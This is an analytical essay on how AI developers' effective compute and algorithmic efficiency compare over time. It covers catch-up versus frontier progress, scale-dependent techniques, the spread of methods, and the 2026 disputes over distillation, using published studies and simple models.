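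Effective compute also depends on chips. If OpenAI's training runs grew threefold in that year, the 3.4-fold figure would imply almost no gain from algorithms, and the 24-fold figure would imply an eightfold gain. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show directly how much of each improvement came from larger runs.

Loss also doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability, but not its maximum.

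This may explain why broader measures show no bend in early 2026. Techkoll describes a METR research note that compares the loss curve with Epoch AI's capability index and one of METR's own. METR suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improvement in this skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. This fits the timing, since Epoch AI's index had already begun rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. Frontier progress at that time came mainly from later stages of training, so an estimate based on loss would have been close to zero.

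### Which rate belongs in which calculation

The right rate depends on whether the capability in question already exists:

| Question | Rate to use |
|---|---|
| When will the Follower reach a level that the Leader has already reached? | Catch-up progress for that capability |
| When will a known capability need less compute than a legal reporting threshold? | Catch-up progress for that capability |
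| When will the Leader reach a level that nobody has reached? | Frontier progress, combined with growth in the Leader's compute |
| How is the ratio of effective compute changing? | Each developer's own efficiency gain, at its own scale |

It is an easily overlooked mistake to apply the catch-up rate to the Follower and the frontier rate to the Leader. Suppose catch-up progress is tenfold a year and frontier progress is threefold. Multiplying the Follower's 10^26 FLOP by ten each year and the Leader's 10^27 by three would give the Follower 10^28 of effective compute after two years and the Leader 9 × 10^27. The Follower would seem to have taken the lead without buying any more chips.

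Catch-up progress on a capability begins only once somebody has reached it, so that conclusion does not follow. After one year the Follower matches the Leader's starting level, but by then the Leader is at 3 × 10^27. The Follower reaches that level a year later, when the Leader is at 9 × 10^27. It stays one year and a factor of three behind. The Leader still has 10 times the compute, but distillation and the other advantages of going second keep the gap much smaller than that. To pass the Leader, the Follower would need better methods of its own, which estimates of catch-up progress do not measure.

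## Checking whether a technique gains more at large scale

The constant ratio of 10 depends on every technique giving the same multiplier at both developers' scales. If a technique saves a larger share of compute in larger runs, the Leader gains more than the Follower even when both adopt it on the same day.

### What a steeper scaling curve does

Without the irreducible loss, the scaling law is A·C^(-α), where C is compute. A technique can lower A, raise α, or do both. Lowering A has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale, so it preserves the ratio of the leader's compute to a competitor's. If a technique raises α, that factor is larger in larger runs.

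Suppose both developers switch from a method with exponent α to one with a higher exponent α'. A may differ between the methods, but both developers have the same A under either one, so it cancels out of the ratio of their reducible losses. If the Leader has R times the Follower's compute, the Follower's reducible loss is R^α times the Leader's before the switch and R^α' times afterwards.

To express this change in compute, find the ratio R* that would have produced the new ratio of losses under the old method:

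(R*)^α = R^α'

R* = R^(α'/α)

If α'/α is 1.2, a ratio of 10 becomes 10^1.2, or about 16, in the old method's compute. The ratio is still 10 in the new method's compute, because the Follower would still need ten times as many chips to match the Leader. The rise to 16 reflects a real change in relative performance, because the Follower's reducible loss rises from 1.43 to 1.53 times the Leader's when α goes from 0.155 to 0.186.

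The compute-equivalent gain in this example grows as C^0.2, so it is 1.6 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that triples the Follower's effective compute therefore multiplies the Leader's by about 4.8. The difference in loss between them falls only from 0.030 to 0.029, whereas a technique that tripled effective compute for both would cut it to 0.025. The gain shrinks at smaller scales, and below about 4 × 10^23 FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, so a developer that tested it only in small runs would reject it.

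A single switch of this kind does not permanently lengthen the lag. The Follower needs a tenfold improvement on the new method to reach the Leader's new level. This again takes 2.1 years if later techniques triple that method's efficiency every year for both developers.

### How to run the test

To find out whether a gain depends on scale, a developer has to compare the old and new methods at several compute budgets. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained eight transformer designs at a series of budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. For each new design, they divided the compute the standard transformer needed to reach a given loss by the compute the new design needed, then plotted this ratio against compute. A flat line means a constant gain, and a rising line means a higher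 scaling exponent. A falling line would mean that the technique helps most at small budgets.

Two of the changes, the boundary operator and model growth, produced rising lines. The boundary operator rescales the signal that passes between parts of the network and adds back an early representation of the text. Model growth starts with a shallower network and copies a block of its layers partway through training. A third change, using more layers for a given width, produced a flat line. The last column of the table applies each slope to two developers, one with 10 times the compute of the other.

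| Change to the standard transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | A ratio of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | about 1.08 | about 1.08 | 10 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 10.6 |
| Boundary operator, extra layers and model growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the rising lines. In a standard transformer, each further layer changes the signal by a smaller fraction, so the deepest layers contribute little. Larger models have more of these underused layers, so a technique that makes them contribute more helps a larger model more.

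Poorly chosen training settings can hide a real scaling advantage or create a false one. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary operator with settings chosen for the standard transformer, its exponent advantage disappeared. Conversely, an old method with settings that suit only small runs will seem to fall behind as runs grow. The researchers therefore tuned each design separately, including its learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the amount of text per parameter.

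They also tested their fitted curve by training a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using model growth and eight times the largest amount of compute in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. The gain at that size was 1.8, and the curves imply 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. The test is good evidence for the new design's curve but weaker evidence for the gain, because the researchers relied on the standard transformer's fitted curve instead of training one at the larger size. The Leader's run is also about 800,000 times larger than their largest.

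### Where past gains came from

Researchers long assumed that changes to a network's design affect A but not the exponent. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 rests on the same assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that total from the gains of individual techniques. This study is separate from *Meek Models*, which Hans Gundlach also led.

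The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss without each modern component. The gains were small, ranging from under 5% for different learning-rate schedules to 87% for a change in how the network normalizes its internal signals. Multiplying these gains together with the gain from replacing the LSTM (the usual design for language models before the transformer) gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was only 7.9 times.

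Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design depend on one another. If so, removing one can hurt more than adding it originally helped, and separate estimates of each part's gain count some of the same benefit more than once. Anyone who multiplies the gains from a list of published techniques is likely to overestimate what a developer gets by adopting all of them.

Even 22 times is far short of 22,000, so the researchers varied the scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio of 1.39. If one developer had 10 times as much compute as another and both switched from LSTMs to transformers, the ratio between them, measured in LSTM compute, would rise to about 24. Later improvements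 to the transformer had a much smaller effect. A version with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so switching from it to the modern transformer would raise a ratio of 10 only to about 11.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the split between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but the Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size. The older rule wastes more compute at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule is about 130 times as compute-efficient at the Follower's scale and about 380 times at the Leader's.

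Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, with the older split | 352 |
| Correcting the split between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else the study counted | 2.6 |

Since these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which add. On that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

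Neither change can widen the gap between the Leader and the Follower now, because developers at this level have used transformers for years and know how to split their compute. The result matters more for interpreting past rates of progress. Compute in notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and much of the progress that seemed to come from new techniques may have come from applying a few old ones to larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, all the techniques together may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring from better chips.

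A follower whose compute stays constant should therefore expect slower progress than the historical average. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the study. It reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, and most of that slower progress still came from the switch to transformers. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual threefold estimate implies. Catch-up rates measured directly from the smallest runs to reach a score are less affected by this problem, because they count compute that smaller developers actually used.

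### How far to trust the 88% figure

The change from 7.9 to 29 lies within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so it is fairly strong evidence that this gain grew with scale. The 88%, however, depends on extrapolation. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the models of 2023. The Leader's run is another five orders of magnitude larger than those models.

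Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total over such a wide range of compute. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a total of 6,930 times, about twice the figure in the current version, but scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% in both. There is also little published work on how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might reduce their disadvantage.

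The study also did not test changes in training data. Epoch AI considers better data a strong rival explanation for rapid progress, partly because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than recipes at 10^19 FLOP also supports this explanation. Better data could change the exponent, so the two explanations may overlap. On current evidence, a few scale-dependent changes probably produced a large part of past pretraining gains, but their share is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

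### Which techniques depend on scale today

The effect on the Leader's advantage over the Follower depends on whether the next techniques are scale-dependent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent techniques, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little or even cause harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. From published results, it estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, a design that divides parts of the network into many "experts" and runs only a few for each token. It classes both as compute-dependent. The gains it found for compute-independent techniques were below 2 times. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) estimates that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of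 the cumulative gain. Josephson, who co-authored the first study, acknowledges that its classification rests partly on the literature rather than on tests at many scales.

In its own experiments, the team trained two small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
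|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention saves work by considering only some of those tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the calculation. Both hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, which fits the definition of compute-dependent, though neither produced a substantial gain.

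The results for the supposedly compute-independent techniques are more surprising. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so the line in Chen and colleagues' test falls instead of staying flat. If that decline continued, these techniques would narrow the Leader's advantage. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every run had the same number of steps. The measurements also conflict in places. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 against 3.54 for the baseline, which should have put its gain above 1. The experiments support the idea that techniques differ in how they scale, but they do not reliably show which group each technique belongs to.

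Mixture-of-experts is probably the most important unsettled case in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. Both studies find that the gain grows, but their estimates differ too much for either to give a usable slope. If the gain does grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues have underestimated the share of progress that depends on scale.

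The evidence on optimizers is mixed too. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same exponent for AdamW as for a much simpler optimizer. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a large difference between optimizers in random-feature regression, a simplified model of learning. With data resembling natural language, the exponent was 0.31 for an advanced optimizer and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. These exponents describe how loss falls with model size rather than compute, and Ramani and Jain note that the advantage may fade in large language models. For now, experiments on real language models are better evidence, and they suggest that a new optimizer mostly provides a gain that stays constant with scale.

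Much less is known about reinforcement learning, even though it has produced many of the recent improvements. It strengthens successful attempts, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought reports that small models level off at much lower performance than larger models trained for longer. It therefore thinks these gains probably depend on scale, but nobody has published a clean curve of gain against compute. Someone comparing two actual developers can measure the effect of a pretraining technique but would have to guess at the effect of a reinforcement learning technique.

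### Whether frequent measurement removes the effect

Davidson argues that scale dependence matters little for a different question, whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a rapid feedback loop. In such a loop, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. Many models of this loop depend on a quantity r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is high enough, progress accelerates even without more chips.

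Scale-dependent techniques can make r look too high. Suppose a company discovers a technique when its training runs use 10^22 FLOP and measures the gain after its runs have grown to 10^25 FLOP. Part of the measured gain comes from the additional compute, and compute would hardly grow during a fast feedback loop. Davidson replies that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs grow only a little between measurements.

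Davidson's hypothetical company shows that the correction for larger runs might be small. Its 2026 methods have a gain of about 3.3 in a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To remove the effect of scale, the company tests the same methods at its 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. The older methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the gain is 2.5. The figures are only illustrative, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure gains.

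The reply does not apply to the gap between the Leader and the Follower. In a feedback loop, the comparison is between one developer's runs at two dates, and measuring more often brings the sizes of those runs closer together. The Leader and the Follower differ tenfold in compute on the same date, and measuring more often does not change that. In Davidson's example, the gain rises by a third when compute triples. If it kept rising at that rate, it would be 1.8 times as large for a developer with ten times the compute. One year of such progress would then raise the ratio of the Leader's effective compute to the Follower's from 10 to 18, measured in terms of the previous year's methods.

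Dividing the year into shorter periods does not help either. If the 1.2-fold rise in the exponent from the earlier case happens in twelve equal monthly steps, the Leader gains only about 4% more than the Follower each month. Multiplied together, the monthly gains still raise the ratio from 10 to 15.3, compared with 15.8 for one annual measurement.

Davidson's argument does support a more limited conclusion that favors the Follower. If most of a year's gain is available without larger runs, a developer with a fixed number of chips can keep reaching levels that once required far more compute, though it gains less than the Leader does. One technique a year with a slope like the one Chen and colleagues measured for model growth would raise the ratio only modestly, from 10 to about 13 after three years. A single technique as scale-dependent as the transformer was in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments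 would raise it more than that.

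## Establishing who has a technique and when others get it

So far we have assumed that the Leader and the Follower adopt every improvement on the same day. In practice, one developer usually has a technique first. The gap between the two then depends on how long the other takes to get it, and on whether it gets a method, a dataset or a finished model. A method or dataset makes a developer's own training more efficient, while a finished model provides a capability without changing the developer's methods.

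### How techniques spread

Developers can get methods, and sometimes datasets, from papers and technical reports. For example, Keller Jordan and collaborators published Muon in December 2024, and in July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a very large model trained with a variant of it. Much of that delay is the time it takes to test a method at scale and finish a training run. Papers also omit details. Chen and colleagues' boundary operator lost its scaling advantage under settings meant for the standard transformer, so a follower that knew the idea but not the right settings might have dismissed it.

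Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so others get its capabilities on the day of release. The files also reveal the network's design, but usually not the training data. Many developers start from such models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that 770 of the models on a public leaderboard came from just 211 base models. But others can get a capability this way only if a developer releases the weights, and the best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months.

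People who change employers take their knowledge of methods with them, including unpublished knowledge of what failed, and can start using it within weeks. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. Outsiders can see who moved but not which techniques they took, so it is hard to estimate how long techniques take to reach other companies this way.

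Followers can also rediscover a method. Knowing that a rival has succeeded makes this easier, because it shows which direction is worth the effort. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its training. This example is disputed because, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning.

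Thieves can copy any files a company stores, possibly within hours. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters. Those secrets concerned hardware more than training methods. Stolen model weights would give one follower the same access that an open-weight release gives everyone.

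Finally, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) transfers parts of a finished capability, and it can begin as soon as the leader lets customers use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting outputs from an older Anthropic model when Anthropic released a new one, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

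### What a delay is worth

Suppose that both developers use the same techniques, but the Follower gets each one τ years after the Leader. If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, then after t years the Leader's efficiency is g^t and the Follower's is g^(t−τ). With a compute ratio of R, the ratio of their effective compute is

R·g^t / g^(t−τ) = R·g^τ

The time t cancels, so a constant delay raises the ratio once and then keeps it there. For the Leader and the Follower, R is 10:

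| Delay | Effective ratio at threefold annual progress | Effective ratio at tenfold annual progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Three months | 13 | 18 |
| Six months | 17 | 32 |
| One year | 30 | 100 |

Secrecy helps the Leader more when progress is faster. At threefold annual progress, a six-month delay helps the Leader as much as having 73% more chips would. At tenfold annual progress, it helps more than tripling the number of chips would. If progress speeds up from the first rate to the second, the ratio rises from 17 to 32 over six months, because the Follower is still receiving techniques from the slower period during that time.

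A delay of τ lengthens the Follower's lag by exactly τ, whatever the rate of progress. With a six-month delay, the Follower is 2.6 years behind at the slower rate and 1.5 years behind at the faster one. Secrecy accounts for about a fifth of the lag at the slower rate and a third at the faster one.

In practice, some techniques reach the Follower later than others, and only those the Leader keeps to itself raise the ratio. If half of the Leader's threefold annual gain (in logarithms) comes from published work that both developers adopt immediately, a six-month delay on the other half raises the ratio from 10 to about 13. The Follower may also have secrets, which lower the ratio. If it publishes its discoveries instead, the Leader can apply them to ten times as many chips. A reader commented under the Interconnects article that Chinese developers tend to document their methods and release their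 models, so Anthropic can learn from them too.

Finding τ is the hard part. A published technique at least has a publication date, but outsiders have to infer from a company's models that it has a secret one.

### Looking for a "secret sauce"

If a developer has methods that others lack, its models should score higher than other models trained at about the same time with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for such differences among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and estimated training compute with the usual formula, 6ND. Their regression is

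ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β·log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which the researchers use because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share from one period to the next, across three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer term captures whatever lets one company consistently do better than others with equal compute. Ten major companies each have their own developer term, and other developers share one of three terms, for smaller, medium and larger developers. The remainder is specific to each model.

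The estimate of β is 0.79, so multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The term for the last period is 0.69, so a model from the first period would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute to match one from the last. The table gives the main results on this scale.

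| Comparison | Factor of compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress between the first and last periods | 7.5 |
| Most efficient major developer, relative to small developers | 61 |
| DeepSeek, the least efficient of the ten, relative to small developers | 2.3 |
| A developer's efficient models (90th percentile) relative to its inefficient ones (10th) | 41 |
| Growth in the compute of the highest-scoring model | about 5,000 |
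| Fall in compute needed for a score of 15%, major developers only | 50 |
| The same fall, including small developers | about 8,000 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance of frontier models to compute. Their estimate is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They summarise the range as 80–90% and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

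Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Google's Flan-UL2 reached the 15% threshold with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4. Shared progress and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to that 50-fold fall in compute. Mertens and colleagues therefore think the "secret sauce" helps developers more to fit existing capabilities into smaller models than to extend a lead at the frontier. They also infer that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume, since so much of the gain stays with particular companies.

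### How far to trust those estimates

The 80–90% figure depends heavily on how much compute the best models used, which their developers often keep secret. For GPT-4.5, the researchers use an outside estimate that works out to 10^27.6 FLOP and acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. If the true number were ten times lower, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9 to the improvement in log-odds since Llama 2, assuming β stayed the same.

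As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for proprietary models. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the last period's best model, but the compute figure for V3 is too high. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP corresponds to all of them. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, while the study's figure is eighty times. At the study's value of β, a fourfold increase explains roughly a quarter of the improvement in log-odds between the two models, whereas an eightyfold increase explains roughly four fifths. Correcting the data would also change β, so this doesn't give the true share, but the check supports the headline figure much less than it seems to.

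The evidence for secrets at the leading companies is also weak. The margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that these companies may have no advantage over small developers. The point estimate makes OpenAI 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which in the delay model is a lead of about 17 months if efficiency triples each year. But the overcount for V3 makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

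Oddly, nearly all of the estimated shared progress falls between the first and second periods, since the terms for the second and third are almost identical. Among the 122 models from major developers, estimated shared progress is only about 2.2-fold, and the data are also consistent with no shared progress.

The falls in compute for a fixed score are large partly because the researchers leave some of the compute out of their count. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller network to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP roughly cover the imitation training and exclude the training of the larger model. A follower could achieve the same saving only if it already had a larger model. The 8,000-fold figure has even less support, because the paper mentions it in passing and does not show the analysis.

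Most of these results also rest on one benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was 11-fold and the spread among a developer's own models was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had targeted mathematics. The main data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which have produced much of the progress since. The balance at the frontier may have changed by 2026, since Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had come to dominate at Anthropic. The study is good evidence that developers differ a great deal in efficiency, especially with small models, but it does not show how much more efficient the leaders' secrets make them today.

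### The 2026 dispute over distillation

During 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling US models without permission. In February, Anthropic said three companies had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, as Yusuf Mahmood recounted in written testimony. In April, the White House made the accusation too. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

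The most sweeping accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, often through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

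The agencies describe a plausible scale of use, but the volume of data does not show how much it improved the models. They also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 to help train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions.

Anthropic added a much larger case that month, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to the US radio station WDEZ. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases covered, a distillation case, involved its strongest class of models.

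The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to questions about the agencies' advisory. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusations were unfounded.

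The most specific reply came in July from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, after Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Xian pointed out on X that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several outside experts also objected that officials had shown no evidence and that copyright does not cover a model's output.

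Xian's timeline is a good argument against K3 being essentially a copy of Fable, since pretraining alone takes longer than two weeks. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in a short final stage of training, or distilled older Claude models earlier. If MiniMax could redirect its traffic within a day, two weeks is long enough to collect a lot of data.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group credits Chinese developers' own methods. He says a chip shortage pushed them to find much more efficient ways to compute attention (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). That could explain part of the narrow gap, but Burke does not estimate how much.

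Interconnects estimates the amount of data from Anthropic's February figures. At 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150–400 billion tokens, most of them at MiniMax. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model, was fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens of example answers. The data could have noticeably improved the later stages of training at Moonshot and MiniMax, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. The article still doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, noting that outputs from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, so using them well takes research.

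That judgement predates the Alibaba accusation, which involves about nine times as many exchanges as the three earlier cases combined. On the evidence so far, distillation probably helped several of these companies with particular skills, such as coding and using software tools. To measure how much it helped, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and none of the accused companies has published such a test.

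### Why distillation gives access without a lead

The Follower can't distil a model before the Leader has built it. Suppose the Leader uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the Follower needs three more months to collect outputs and train on them. Even a perfect copy would only match a model the Leader had finished six months earlier. By then, the Leader's effective compute would have grown by a factor of 1.7 at threefold annual progress, or 3.2 at tenfold.

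Both factors are far below the original ratio of 10, so distillation could remove most of the Follower's disadvantage, though the Follower remains behind even with a copy. This makes distillation a serious concern for anyone worried about the spread of an existing capability.

The Follower also doesn't learn how the Leader trained its model. It gets examples of good answers, which are valuable training data up to roughly the level of the model that wrote them. To go further, it needs its own methods and compute. Interconnects explains that reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model in this stage has to practise on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

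Distillation still gives a developer with few chips access to more compute, because the leader's hardware generates the training data. It is cheaper and less risky than building a large cluster, and easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues that chip controls remain useful because large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. That is true, but controls on chip sales alone do not stop the follower from using the leader's chips remotely.

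A distilled model can surpass its teacher if its developer keeps only the best outputs and then trains it further. Interconnects gives an example from Anthropic, where a version of the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A follower can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and the agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among those that the Chinese companies used. ABC News quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese developers distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Interconnects calls it unlikely, but not impossible, that they will pass the American frontier this way. If one did, its lead would come from its own additions and the compute that distillation had saved.

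Leaders can slow distillation. After researchers began building on the reasoning text that Google's Gemini models displayed, Google started hiding it, probably out of fear of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. The surest defence is to stop selling direct access to the best models, though Interconnects doubts any leading company will do this.

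The delay model gives only an upper limit on what a leader gains by withholding its models, since followers would still learn many techniques from papers and departing employees. The leader would also lose revenue that could have paid for chips.

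## Judging whether compute itself produces better algorithms

Developers use their chips to look for new methods as well as to train finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% for experiments. The Leader has ten times the Follower's chips, so it can run many more experiments and may find better methods sooner.

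Progress is exogenous if it arrives no matter who does the research, as a threefold annual gain might. It is endogenous if it depends on a developer's own inputs, such as its researchers and experiments. Exogenous progress leaves the ratio between the Leader and the Follower at 10, but endogenous progress can raise it well above that unless the Follower copies what the Leader finds.

### The research law

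Economists usually describe endogenous progress with a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1-β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute and θ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 because parallel experiments partly duplicate one another. If λ is 0.5, ten times the experimental compute makes progress only 3.2 times as fast. The exponent β reflects that ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research inputs rise. Other models use the same law with different inputs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, uses research spending as the input.

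Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = θ·E^λ·A^(-β)

On a steady growth path g is constant, so efficiency has to grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Suppose that the Leader and the Follower are completely isolated from each other, have the same θ and expand their chips at the same rate. They then have the same g, and for each of them A^β = θ·E^λ/g. Both θ and g cancel when the Leader's equation is divided by the Follower's. If the Leader has R times the experimental compute, its efficiency is R^(λ/β) times the Follower's. It also has R times the training compute, so the ratio of their effective compute is

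R·R^(λ/β) = R^(1+λ/β)

With R = 10 and λ = β, the ratio is 100.

On a steady path, λ/β is the quantity r from Davidson's argument about feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 because they assume that efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Across that interval, the ratio for the isolated pair would range from 28 to 3,300.

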